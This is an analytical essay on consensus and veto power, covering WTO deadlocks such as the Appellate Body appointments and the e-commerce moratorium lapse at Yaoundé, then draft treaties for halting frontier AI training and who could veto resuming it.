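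The paper argues that both market size and procedure matter. Members arrive at the WTO already unequal, and no procedure can change the size of their markets. But large members would also lose a lot by leaving, so the paper argues that they would probably tolerate some reforms. It criticises the Green Room, the rushed conferences every two years and the habit of treating negotiations as a contest for concessions. It also suggests stricter conditions on trade deals outside the WTO.

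In the worked example, the consensus rule does not itself create the 100 million at risk. But the chance of retaliation depends partly on procedure, because an objector who has to speak alone at the end of a conference is easy to identify and blame. WTO law also limits the amount at risk, since a member that has bound a tariff in its WTO commitments cannot lawfully raise it just to punish an objector. Preferences lack this protection because, as an Asian delegate complained to Kwa, they are voluntary and the country granting them can change them overnight. Making preferences binding would probably do more to embolden an African ambassador to object than a seat in the Green Room would.

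Some reforms would harm small states. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* suggests raising the implicit costs of a veto so that members block only to defend important interests. If this added 10 million to the cost of every objection, a small state that stood to lose 40 million from a proposal would no longer object, because its expected penalty would rise from 35 million to 45 million. The large state would still object, because its expected cost would rise from 5 million to only 15 million.

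### Whether voting would help

Defenders of consensus can reply that weak states would have even less under the alternatives. They are clearly right about weighted voting. The small state that keeps quiet under consensus loses 40 million, and it would lose the same amount if the others outvoted it. But under consensus the proposer first has to frighten, persuade or pay it, and sometimes fails. The poorer members left Doha with a declaration on patents and public health and the ACP states' waiver. They would have had less to bargain with if the United States and the EU had held most of the votes.

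Consensus is harder to compare with majority voting in which each member has one vote. If 100 of 165 members oppose a proposal, its sponsors must keep all 100 from objecting under consensus, but under majority voting they need to win over only 18 to reach 83. Majority voting therefore leaves sponsors with fewer opponents to pressure, although it would also let 83 poor countries pass a proposal themselves. A secret ballot would hide the objectors and remove most of the penalty for objecting. The WTO's rules of procedure provide for ballots, but any member may ask for a show of cards or a roll call instead.

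None of this refutes *Making Offers They Can't Refuse*, which argues that consensus gives weak states too little control but doesn't claim that voting would give them more. A state too weak to go elsewhere still has good reason to want the right to block a decision. Delegations seem to see it similarly. *WTO retreat fails to bridge positions on decision-making processes* (Kanth, 2024) reports that trade envoys spent a day discussing the question in Geneva in July 2024 and could not agree on a replacement for consensus.

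### What silence means

The minutes of a meeting don't show why a state did not object. The state may have been satisfied with the text, taken something in exchange for its silence, or been afraid to object. Its only delegate may also have been in another meeting.

Tanzania fits all three main explanations. It arrived at Doha opposing talks on the Singapore issues and ended by expressing a "sense of happiness" with the result. A week later the World Bank and the IMF agreed to cut its debt payments by $3 billion. Kwa places these facts side by side, but countries take years to qualify for such relief, so the timing is weak evidence that the two were linked. Tanzania may also have meant what it said. South Africa's minister, Alec Erwin, told the African and ACP delegations on the last morning that the text gave them two more years to study the issues, which was what they had been asking for.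 Botswana, Egypt, Kenya and Mauritius also found the text acceptable, while Belize and Jamaica thought the group had lost.

African governments' rare use of the WTO's courts is just as hard to interpret. Until 2022 Tunisia was the only African country that had ever filed a complaint, against Morocco over school exercise books. The reasons Van der Ven and Luke list include fear of retaliation by donors, the expense, the lack of staff and the difficulty of making a larger country comply. *African Agency in Global Trade Governance*, which also draws on interviews with African missions, describes African states as outspoken. It finds that they joined others in vetoing agreement when rich members pushed development issues aside, and that those members' public promises about development helped them to do so.

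Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If a government was satisfied, the text should have moved closer to its written demands between the day it objected and the day it stopped. Researchers could check this for Nigeria by comparing its statement of 29 October with the final declaration. If powerful states were buying silence, they should have given more new aid and market access to former opponents than to similar countries that had always supported the text.

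To detect fear, researchers would need to compare states with similar interests but different amounts at risk. They could compare a country whose exports enter the American market under a revocable preference with one that has a binding trade agreement. Comparing the same country before and after it signs such an agreement would be better still. If it objects more often afterwards, fear probably contributed to its earlier silence. Records of how soon governments recall ambassadors who object would also help, as would dated instructions from capitals, though governments tend to keep those instructions closed for decades. Counting punishments would be a poor substitute because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out.

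## Which states block consensus today

In the main public deadlocks of 2026, the objectors were the United States, India, Brazil, Türkiye and Russia. Where anyone has counted the governments on the other side, they numbered between about 100 and 164. Objectors are much easier to count than silent governments, which rarely explain themselves, because objections have to be made publicly.

### Empty seats on the Appellate Body

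On 24 November 2026 the United States again refused a request to start choosing judges for the WTO's Appellate Body. Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the request in the Dispute Settlement Body, which handles trade disputes and includes all WTO members. It was the group's 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The group had 130 members when it made its 86th attempt in April 2025.

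The United States objected to each replacement as judges on the WTO's Appellate Body finished their four-year terms. In December 2019, the body no longer had the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. The other members cannot override the objection by vote, because the WTO's rules on disputes require consensus for appointments and provide no alternative if consensus fails.

The United States complains that the judges invented rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to. In October it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also rejects the argument that the body should go back to work while members discuss how to reform it. At the November meeting, more than 25 members spoke in favour of filling the seats, to no effect.

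The empty seats also help the United States when it loses a case. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, which left the ruling unresolved (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them, so the arrangement doesn't help countries with complaints against it.

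In March 2019 the United States stopped the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body from considering Venezuela's request for a panel on American sanctions. WTO rules are supposed to prevent any single member from denying a complainant a hearing. If a government asks a second time for a panel, members set one up unless there is a consensus not to, just as they do when adopting rulings. But adopting a meeting's agenda takes an ordinary consensus, which one member can block. The United States, which no longer recognised Nicolás Maduro's government, blocked Venezuela's request by refusing to accept the agenda.

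Brazil may soon find out whether the United States will do this to a larger country. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States had imposed them after investigations under Section 301, a law it also used before the WTO existed. It objected to the panel, as any member may on a first request. If Brazil asks again, an objection to the panel will no longer be enough to block it.

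### India against 131 members

The plurilateral Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement would commit the governments that join to publish their rules for foreign investors and simplify their permits. Its supporters first tried to add it to the WTO's rules at the ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in February 2024. By October 2026, all twelve of their attempts had failed, according to Trade β Blog.

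India did not make all of these refusals alone. Türkiye's minister withdrew his country's objection at the opening session of the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé. That left India alone against 129 participants, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. By October there were 131 participants, or 79% of the membership.

India argues that deals among some members undermine an organisation meant to make rules for all of them, and that investment is outside the WTO's mandate. Past negotiations give the second argument some support. African ministers refused to negotiate on investment at Cancún in 2003, and the next year all members ruled out such negotiations for the rest of the Doha Round. Supporters can reply that the new agreement deals with paperwork and does not cover the investor rights that caused most of the earlier dispute.

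Since India would take on no obligations, its objection makes most sense as a defence of the veto itself. If groups of willing members could write new rules and add them to the treaty, India could no longer block those rules to get what it wants on agriculture. After the Uruguay Round, it is also not unreasonable to fear rules made by a select group of members. But many of the governments India is blocking are small and poor. Benin, Chad, Grenada and Malawi all joined the agreement, and they are no more able to overcome India's objection than the EU and China are.

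### How the duty ban lapsed at Yaoundé

At the same conference, members let their promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions expire. They had last renewed it in 2024, until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. A government that wanted the promise to end therefore only had to refuse another extension in Yaoundé.

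The United States wanted to make the ban permanent. Participants told Kanth that it later asked for an extension of at least ten years, and finally for one of four years. The compromise text, drafted by Jamaica's minister, would have extended the ban for five years with a review after four, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*.

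According to the United States, Brazil and Turkey blocked the proposal despite its almost universal support. The German broadcaster DW quoted an American official as saying, "It's not US vs Brazil. It's Brazil and Turkey vs 164 members." USTR said the failure also stopped a reform agenda that everyone had endorsed.

Goh (2026), in *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, reports that Brazil gave three reasons for objecting: members had always renewed the ban for about two years, they had never agreed on what an "electronic transmission" was, and a longer ban would limit developing countries' freedom to regulate their digital economies. Brazil proposed continuing the talks in Geneva. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) says that Brazil resisted extending the ban beyond about two years and that the United States would not accept so short an extension.

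DW, by contrast, reports that Brazil wanted four years and was really protesting about agriculture. Brazil did dispute the official report on the farm talks at the closing session, so some connection is plausible, but its stated objections to the duty ban did not depend on that connection.

Türkiye's reasons are much less well documented. At the General Council in May, Türkiye said it would no longer oppose a temporary extension, while Brazil continued to object, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026).

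Many delegates blamed the United States. *MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues; IFDA bid blocked* (Kanth, 2026) quotes a South American participant who complained of "everything being linked" to the ban. Goh reports that the United States privately offered to extend the African Growth and Opportunity Act, which lets many African exports into the American market duty-free, only if African governments accepted a permanent ban. Third World Network describes an African draft that would have extended the ban to June 2031, and an African request for four more years of the trade preferences, which the United States turned down. Both Kanth and Goh were writing for Third World Network, which is critical of American trade policy, and almost all their informants were anonymous. Still, a small state has reason to be careful about objecting when another government can withdraw its trade preferences.

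Brazil almost certainly blocked the last text, since even critics of the United States report its objection. But the American account omits the shorter, two-year renewal. If the United States would not accept two years and Brazil would not accept five, each was blocking a length the other could accept. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, seems to have seen it this way, saying that the two countries in particular needed more time. Delegates can reasonably disagree about which country was being less reasonable, but the failure had very different consequences for them. Brazil regained the right to charge duties, while the United States lost a protection it had enjoyed since 1998.

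The line model described earlier predicts a deal, because if Brazil's ideal was a two-year renewal and the default was none, a four-year renewal would have been no worse for Brazil than a lapse. But Brazil later opposed a four-year renewal too, according to Digital Watch. Either it minded a lapse less than its two-year position implied, or it was holding out for something else, perhaps on agriculture.

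The poorest members also lost out. A proposal to let countries keep special treatment for longer after they leave the official list of least developed countries failed. Ministers had made formal adoption of the reform plan depend on a deal over digital trade, so that failed along with the ban. IISD says the digital trade dispute, in which two large countries disagreed about downloads, blocked the other big decisions. The remaining issues went back to the General Council.

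The United States then went ahead with willing members. In May its ambassador, Joseph Barloon, told the General Council that it would not "sit idly and wait for 166 Members", according to The Nation, a Thai newspaper. Nineteen members joined the first version of a pact to keep electronic transmissions duty-free among themselves. Kanth (2026) reported in *US & allies press WTO members on plurilateral e-com moratorium* that the United States was still pressing others to join in July. By September the pact had 25 members, including the EU, Japan, Britain and Uruguay, according to Third World Network. But the governments most tempted to charge duties have the least reason to sign, so the pact is a poor replacement for the expired moratorium.

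To get around the deadlock, 66 other members adopted interim arrangements at Yaoundé for bringing a separate agreement on electronic commerce into force outside the WTO's rules. Borlini (2026), in *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*, credits Australia, Japan and Singapore with leading this work and sees it as evidence that middle-sized economies can still make rules when consensus fails. The EU and China supported the arrangements. The United States stayed out, reportedly to keep its freedom to regulate at home.

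### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

In November 2026 Brazil was itself blocked by a veto. With Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, it proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The proposal went to a conference in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus.

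About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The treaty has only 128 parties, so the campaign's 130 must include countries outside it, and the Reuters figure is probably a better estimate of support among the parties.

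*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the week. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for legal rules, so its judgements of motive need some caution. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. The majority had initially proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the other side had put alternatives in square brackets beside all the proposal's important words. On Friday night, "protocol" was replaced by "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

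At about two in the morning, Russia still objected to a draft that would have had governments "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate".

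The parties now have two years to write a document, and they have not decided whether it will be legally binding. They must write it by consensus, so Russia and the United States can object again in 2028. A government that dislikes a text can avoid some embarrassment if another government objects to it. According to Løvold, both the United States and Russia gradually weakened the text during the week, but it was Russia that refused it in the last hours.

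ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Some observers and former officers want willing states to write a treaty elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, and most countries have joined that treaty, but the United States and Russia have not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out two of the countries whose weapons its supporters most want to restrict.

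### What the objectors have in common

| Decision | Objectors | On the other side | Default outcome | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing Appellate Body judges | United States | 132 sponsors | Seats stay empty | 102 proposals, no judges |
| Agenda listing Venezuela's complaint (2019) | United States | No published count | No hearing | No panel |
| Adding the investment agreement to WTO rules | India | 131 participants | Agreement stays outside the rules | Twelve failed attempts |
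| Extending the ban on duties on electronic transmissions | Brazil; Türkiye until May | 164 members, by the American count | Ban expires | Ban expired; 25 members have their own pact |
| Negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons | Russia, with US and Israeli opposition to binding rules | About 100 countries | No new rules | Two years to "elaborate" an instrument |

If an equal right to object gave states equal influence, small countries ought to turn up in the second column fairly often. Instead, the four WTO objectors all belong to the G20, a group of large economies that has 19 individual countries as members. If objectors came at random from the WTO's 166 members, the chance of this would be

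19/166 × 18/165 × 17/164 × 16/163, or about 1 in 7,900.

That calculation is not persuasive by itself, because it covers only deadlocks that made the news, and a small state's objection in a technical committee usually doesn't. Small states may also agree with India and let it do the objecting. Sometimes they do get a text changed. According to Kanth, the draft reform declaration at Yaoundé appears to have been amended to meet the concerns of five countries, including Paraguay, which has about seven million people. Still, the pattern in the table would disappear only if small states had won a great many victories that went unreported.

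How long a state can keep objecting probably matters as much as whether it objects. If each objection carried a 1% risk of retaliation, a government that objected 102 times would have a 64% chance of suffering it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰²). The United States has kept objecting for years as if the risk were close to zero. Türkiye withdrew two objections between March and May, though it may simply have been satisfied or changed its mind.

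Brazil has held out despite heavy American duties. The United States attributes the duties to complaints about Brazilian policy that predate Yaoundé, and the first investigation began in 2025. The duties may even have made objecting easier, since a country already subject to them has less reason to fear new ones.

The table is also evidence against the view that great powers simply get their way. The United States wanted the duty ban made permanent and, by its own count, had 163 other members behind a shorter extension, but it still lost. The EU and China both belong to the investment agreement, which India has blocked for them as completely as for Chad. Even on weapons, where the default suited the United States and Russia, they had to accept two years of work on an instrument that may still contain binding rules.

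In all five cases, the side that preferred the default won. Large states are very successful at blocking, but they have about as much trouble as any other state in getting others to agree. The advantage of size is that a state can block repeatedly and lose little by doing so.

Yaoundé also comes close to the test of Steinberg's theory proposed earlier, a case in which the largest markets agree and have a workable way to exit. The United States and the EU both wanted to keep the duty ban and could join a pact without Brazil, but Brazil still objected. Unlike the American and European plan to leave GATT, the pact took nothing away from Brazil, whose exporters kept the same legal right to low tariffs. Going ahead without an objector puts little pressure on it unless it ends up worse off.

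### Reforming consensus by consensus

The American, Indian and Brazilian objections have all contributed to a debate over whether members should use their right to object more sparingly. The nine members that proposed "responsible consensus" in 2024, including small states, wanted to keep the rule but have governments consider the interests of the whole membership before blocking a decision. The ACP and African Groups rejected the word "responsible".

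Little has come of it since the inconclusive retreat of July 2024. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) records that Petter Ølberg, the Norwegian ambassador who led the reform talks in 2025, reported no convergence that July, November and December. In December he also criticised delegations for failing to produce convincing ideas.

The plan that ministers failed to adopt at Yaoundé was mostly a timetable. As a small precaution against a veto, it let the General Council's chair choose who would lead the talks, after consulting members, if the Council could not agree. By the end of June four new facilitators were at work, with Japan's ambassador, Katsuro Nagai, leading the talks on decision-making.

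In September, New Zealand, Norway and Singapore circulated a paper on taking part in plurilateral agreements, India circulated its own on the same subject, and China sent suggestions on a range of issues. When members discussed decision-making in October, they had proposals from China, India and Britain, which, according to the WTO (2026), dealt with the role of plurilateral agreements and flexibility for members of differing capacity. China has an obvious interest in the role of plurilateral agreements because it is a participant in the investment agreement that India is blocking. India has answered complaints about the veto by questioning whether such agreements belong in the WTO at all.

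Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) quotes one expert who read the facilitators' October reports and called them "soul destroying reading". Members scheduled more meetings for November, a session for ambassadors on 9 December and a General Council meeting later that month. They are aiming for some kind of outcome at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028. Nobody at the WTO can make the talks move faster, because each member can also veto changes to the consensus rule.

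Small states are on both sides of this argument. New Zealand, Norway and Singapore have only five or six million people each, but they are rich, they depend on trade, and they can staff a negotiation. A blocked WTO does them serious harm. Poorer small states have more reason to hold on to the power to block consensus, the one formal power they share with the United States.

The ACP Group is on both sides of the dispute over plurilateral agreements. In a paper circulated on 16 October, it insisted that these agreements "must concern issues within the WTO mandate" and are no substitute for decisions by the whole membership. Peter Ungphakorn, who runs Trade β Blog, remarks that much of the paper could have come from India. Yet 40 of the group's 64 members have joined the investment agreement, which India is blocking partly because it says investment is outside the mandate.

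Ungphakorn sees this as a failure to think the matter through. That may be partly true, but a government can like one agreement and still worry about what the next set of willing members might write. The 40 also share the group with 24 others, including Samoa, Kenya and Botswana, that have not joined the agreement. If all the group's members must accept a common paper, the most reluctant have a veto there too, and the 40 may have signed a text that makes it harder to get their own agreement adopted.

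## Who would hold a formal vote on resuming frontier AI training

Nobody holds a veto over resuming frontier AI training like the one WTO members already hold and are arguing over, because training has not been halted and no government appears to have proposed a halt. The closest thing to such a proposal is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed on 21 September. They want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The leaders did not ask for a halt, though such a meeting might lead to one.

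The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Moldova and Singapore, but not the United States or China. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre reported in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

Some officials and lawmakers have gone further than their governments. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to make companies limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, until research has made it safe (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*). American and British legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In July, employees of several AI companies asked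 Washington to help build tools for pacing development, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

The detailed plans for a halt, including the rules for ending it, have come from researchers.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction build it.

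They would rather restrict AI systems by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training, so the draft limits computation instead. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and around two years to reach 10^24.

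Two bodies run the coalition. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, sets policy and makes "proactive" decisions by consensus. If its members disagree, nothing changes. A technical body does the daily work under a director-general, whom the council appoints and can dismiss. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

### How the limit could go up

If the United States wanted to raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP some years into the halt, it would not need a treaty amendment, because the technical body can change the number.

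First, the director-general would have to propose the change. The American government cannot order the director-general to do so, and either council member can block the appointment of a new one.

The proposal would then go to the council, where China could block it alone. The articles are unclear about how it would do so. Article III has the technical body propose changes, which suggests that both governments must approve them, while Article XIV lets the body make changes subject to a veto. On the second reading, a higher limit would pass if neither government objected, as a decision does at the WTO. This matters less with two members, since both are likely to attend the meeting.

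If neither country objected, the new limit would apply to every party. But nobody could start a run above 10^22 FLOP without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either can refuse or demand changes. China could accept a limit of 10^26 and then turn down each American run, and the United States could do the same to China. To resume freely, they would also have to raise the 10^22 threshold or remove the inspectors' power by amendment. The technical body can also pause a run if the system being trained shows worrying abilities.

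The technical body can make narrower exceptions to the training limit for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work the director-general considers safe. Either council member can veto these too.

In an emergency, the director-general can change the limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This power is presumably meant for lowering the limit, since it applies when waiting would create a security risk. Either country could therefore let a lower limit lapse by withholding its approval.

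That veto could prove important because a fixed limit may become looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as training methods improve. The draft bans the research behind those improvements. If the ban failed and the trend continued, after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had originally required

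3^5 × 10^24 = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

To keep the halt equally strict, the technical body would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, and the United States or China could veto each cut. If they didn't agree on a cut, the limit would stay the same and the halt might become less strict.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt on training, including a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems (making systems reliably pursue what people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions appear in their explanation of the plan but not in its articles, so the United States and China could legally resume training for any reason they both accepted.

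### The other parties

Parties outside the council have no vote. They can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore, and attend a conference every three years to review the agreement. The council must send proposed amendments to all parties with its reasons, but the amendments take effect once the council's members agree. An amendment could therefore bind Kenya over its objection, which the WTO's consensus rule would prevent.

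MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions one place where every signatory takes part, a division of the technical body that maintains the list of restricted research. A signatory outside the council can join the council's debates only by invitation. This resembles the WTO's Green Room, except that a member left out of the Green Room can still object when the text reaches the full membership.

The council must also approve short-notice inspections by consensus. Two council members could send inspectors to a French data centre without France's vote, but the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. The same applies when the council decides whether a party has broken the agreement. The drafters expect the two powers to rely heavily on their intelligence services to check on each other.

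Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would have even less of a formal role. Scher and colleagues would encourage it to declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections without becoming a party. Their model is Taiwan's relationship to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

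This is hard to reconcile with Article I of the draft, which allows only parties to own potentially dangerous AI chips or the means of making them. Taken literally, the article would close the factories that supply everyone else. Taiwan would need an exemption, but it could not attend the council's discussion of one, because the council can invite only parties to its debates. At the WTO, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a separate customs territory, it has the same right to object as China.

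A party can leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Leaving would not free it to train, because during those twelve months it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, force.

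On paper these terms apply to the United States and China as well. Article XV does not settle whether a departing council member keeps its veto during the notice period. A member that kept its veto could refuse to approve any new custodian for its chips, and the only way to comply would then be to disable them.

Such gaps are understandable in an illustrative draft. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related online version from If Anyone Builds It, warns that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

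### Why two members

Scher and colleagues defend the small council because they think power over the agreement should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". They think no halt could work without the United States and China, and that most other states would follow once those two agreed. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly, which is easier when fewer governments have to approve a change. Council members also fund the coalition's regular budget.

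Their worry that powerful states will not join as equals has some precedent. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which was set up to govern deep-sea mining and failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting.

The drafters leave the council's final membership to negotiation and expect that it might admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The later summary makes wider membership sound less likely, describing the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Adding a member would require an amendment because it would change how the coalition governs itself, so either country could veto a newcomer.

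A larger council would make it harder to resume too early, but also harder to resume at all. Suppose training has become safe and each council member has a 90% chance of recognising this. If they judge independently, a council of two will unanimously agree to resume 81% of the time, a council of five 59% of the time and a council of 33 3% of the time. Now suppose training is still dangerous and each member has a 50% chance of wrongly approving it. A council of two would unanimously approve it 25% of the time, and a council of five 3% of the time.

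Real governments read the same research and watch one another, so an extra veto would change the odds by less than this. But Scher and colleagues believe that resuming too early could kill everybody, whereas resuming too late mainly deprives people of the benefits of better AI. Someone who shares that view should accept a good deal of unnecessary delay, so two vetoes seem too few.

### Finke's five-year agreement

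In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) focuses on how a halt should end. Finke assumes a limit on computation like MIRI's, but signed by China and all the NATO countries, which would currently make 33 parties, including Iceland.

The agreement would last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. Once the parties had agreed on the conditions, the organisation would judge when they had been met, so a government could veto the conditions but not later increases.

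Agreeing on conditions for resuming training would be difficult even without a conflict of interest. Governments could require that a capable AI system withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours on such attacks and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Governments would have to decide how many hours of failed attacks were enough.

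If they could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke does not say what would happen if they could not agree on an extension either, but the agreement has a five-year term, so presumably both it and the limit would expire.

This makes an objection work very differently from one in the MIRI draft. If 32 parties wanted to keep the halt and Iceland wanted to resume training, Iceland could reject both the conditions and the extension, and the halt would end for everyone. If Iceland were the only party that wanted to keep the halt, it could reject the conditions, but the halt would still end because no other party would support an extension. A lone objector can therefore end the halt but cannot prolong it past the fifth year. The promise not to charge duties on electronic transmissions lapsed in the same way at Yaoundé.

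The party least worried about AI therefore has the strongest negotiating position. It can hold out for weak conditions because it will be content if the talks fail, while a more worried government has to accept almost anything better than no limit.

Finke recognises that, with a fixed end date, AI companies could spend the last years of the halt preparing to train, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. Finke rates time limits low on accuracy, meaning how well they track whether the danger has fallen, but high on verifiability, because anyone can check the date.

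Finke also suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. Iceland would almost certainly not be in it. Fewer vetoes would make it easier to resume training under the MIRI draft, but here they would make the halt more likely to survive, because it expires unless the parties reach an agreement. If each party again had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, a group of five would accept the proposed conditions about 19 times as often as all 33 would.

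The NPT offers another way to avoid an accidental expiry. At the end of its first 25-year term, a majority of the parties could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but expiry was not an option. In 1995 they made it permanent. A halt with a similar clause would continue even if the parties disagreed about its conditions, and a majority would decide for how long.

Governments that want to resume sooner than five years could use Finke's other exit, which is withdrawal. Ending a treaty early normally takes everyone's consent, so any party could hold the rest to the limit during the term. But a party could withdraw by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice, a third of the notice in the MIRI draft, and Finke does not require it to surrender its chips. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that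 long, so parties could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

The government that leaves usually judges what counts as extraordinary. In 2002 the United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states.

### A coalition without the superpowers

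Both of these plans need the United States and China from the start. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b outlines a proposal for middle powers to form a coalition without waiting for either country. Middle powers have some influence but cannot compete seriously in an AI race.

Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. They would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members and set red lines for AI research. If any state crossed a red line, including a superpower, all the members would penalise it together. The penalties would begin with tighter export controls and could end in complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

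The outline has a rule for starting the coalition but no voting rule for allowing training to resume. Members would agree in advance on the penalty for each breach, so they would have less to vote on during a crisis. The starting rule effectively weights countries by money and population instead of counting each government equally. The EU and India could together meet both requirements. Samoa, with about 0.003% of the world's population, would make almost no difference. The 20 countries that signed the September call would not be enough by themselves, because they have only about 6% of the world's population.

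The coalition could limit training by adopting a framework such as Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft. This would leave out Article III, which creates the Executive Council, and Article XIV, which governs amendments. But Article IV still requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs above 10^22 FLOP, so copying it unchanged would give two countries outside the agreement a veto over its members' training. The middle powers would have to write their own rule for raising the limit and then decide whether their smaller members got a veto.

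| Plan | Who votes | Default outcome | Who can veto resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, plus any state they add to the council | The limit stays | The United States or China, each acting alone |
| Finke | All parties, or a named group of them, on the conditions for raising the limit | The agreement ends after five years | Any party during the term, though others can withdraw; nobody afterwards |
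| eva b | No voting rule in the outline | No expiry date in the outline, so limits and penalties stay | Left open; superpowers outside the coalition have no vote |

### Is an open veto better?

On the Shapley-Shubik index described earlier, the United States and China would each have half the power in the MIRI draft's Executive Council, and every other state would have none. In Finke's main version, Iceland and the United States would each have one thirty-third. The MIRI draft is much less equal on paper, but its inequality is written openly into the rules, so it avoids the organized hypocrisy that Steinberg sees at the WTO.

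This candour would let a government know before joining that it was giving up its say over resumption, so it could ask for something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure. Nobody could later cite the silence or absence of Kenya's delegate as consent to a new limit.

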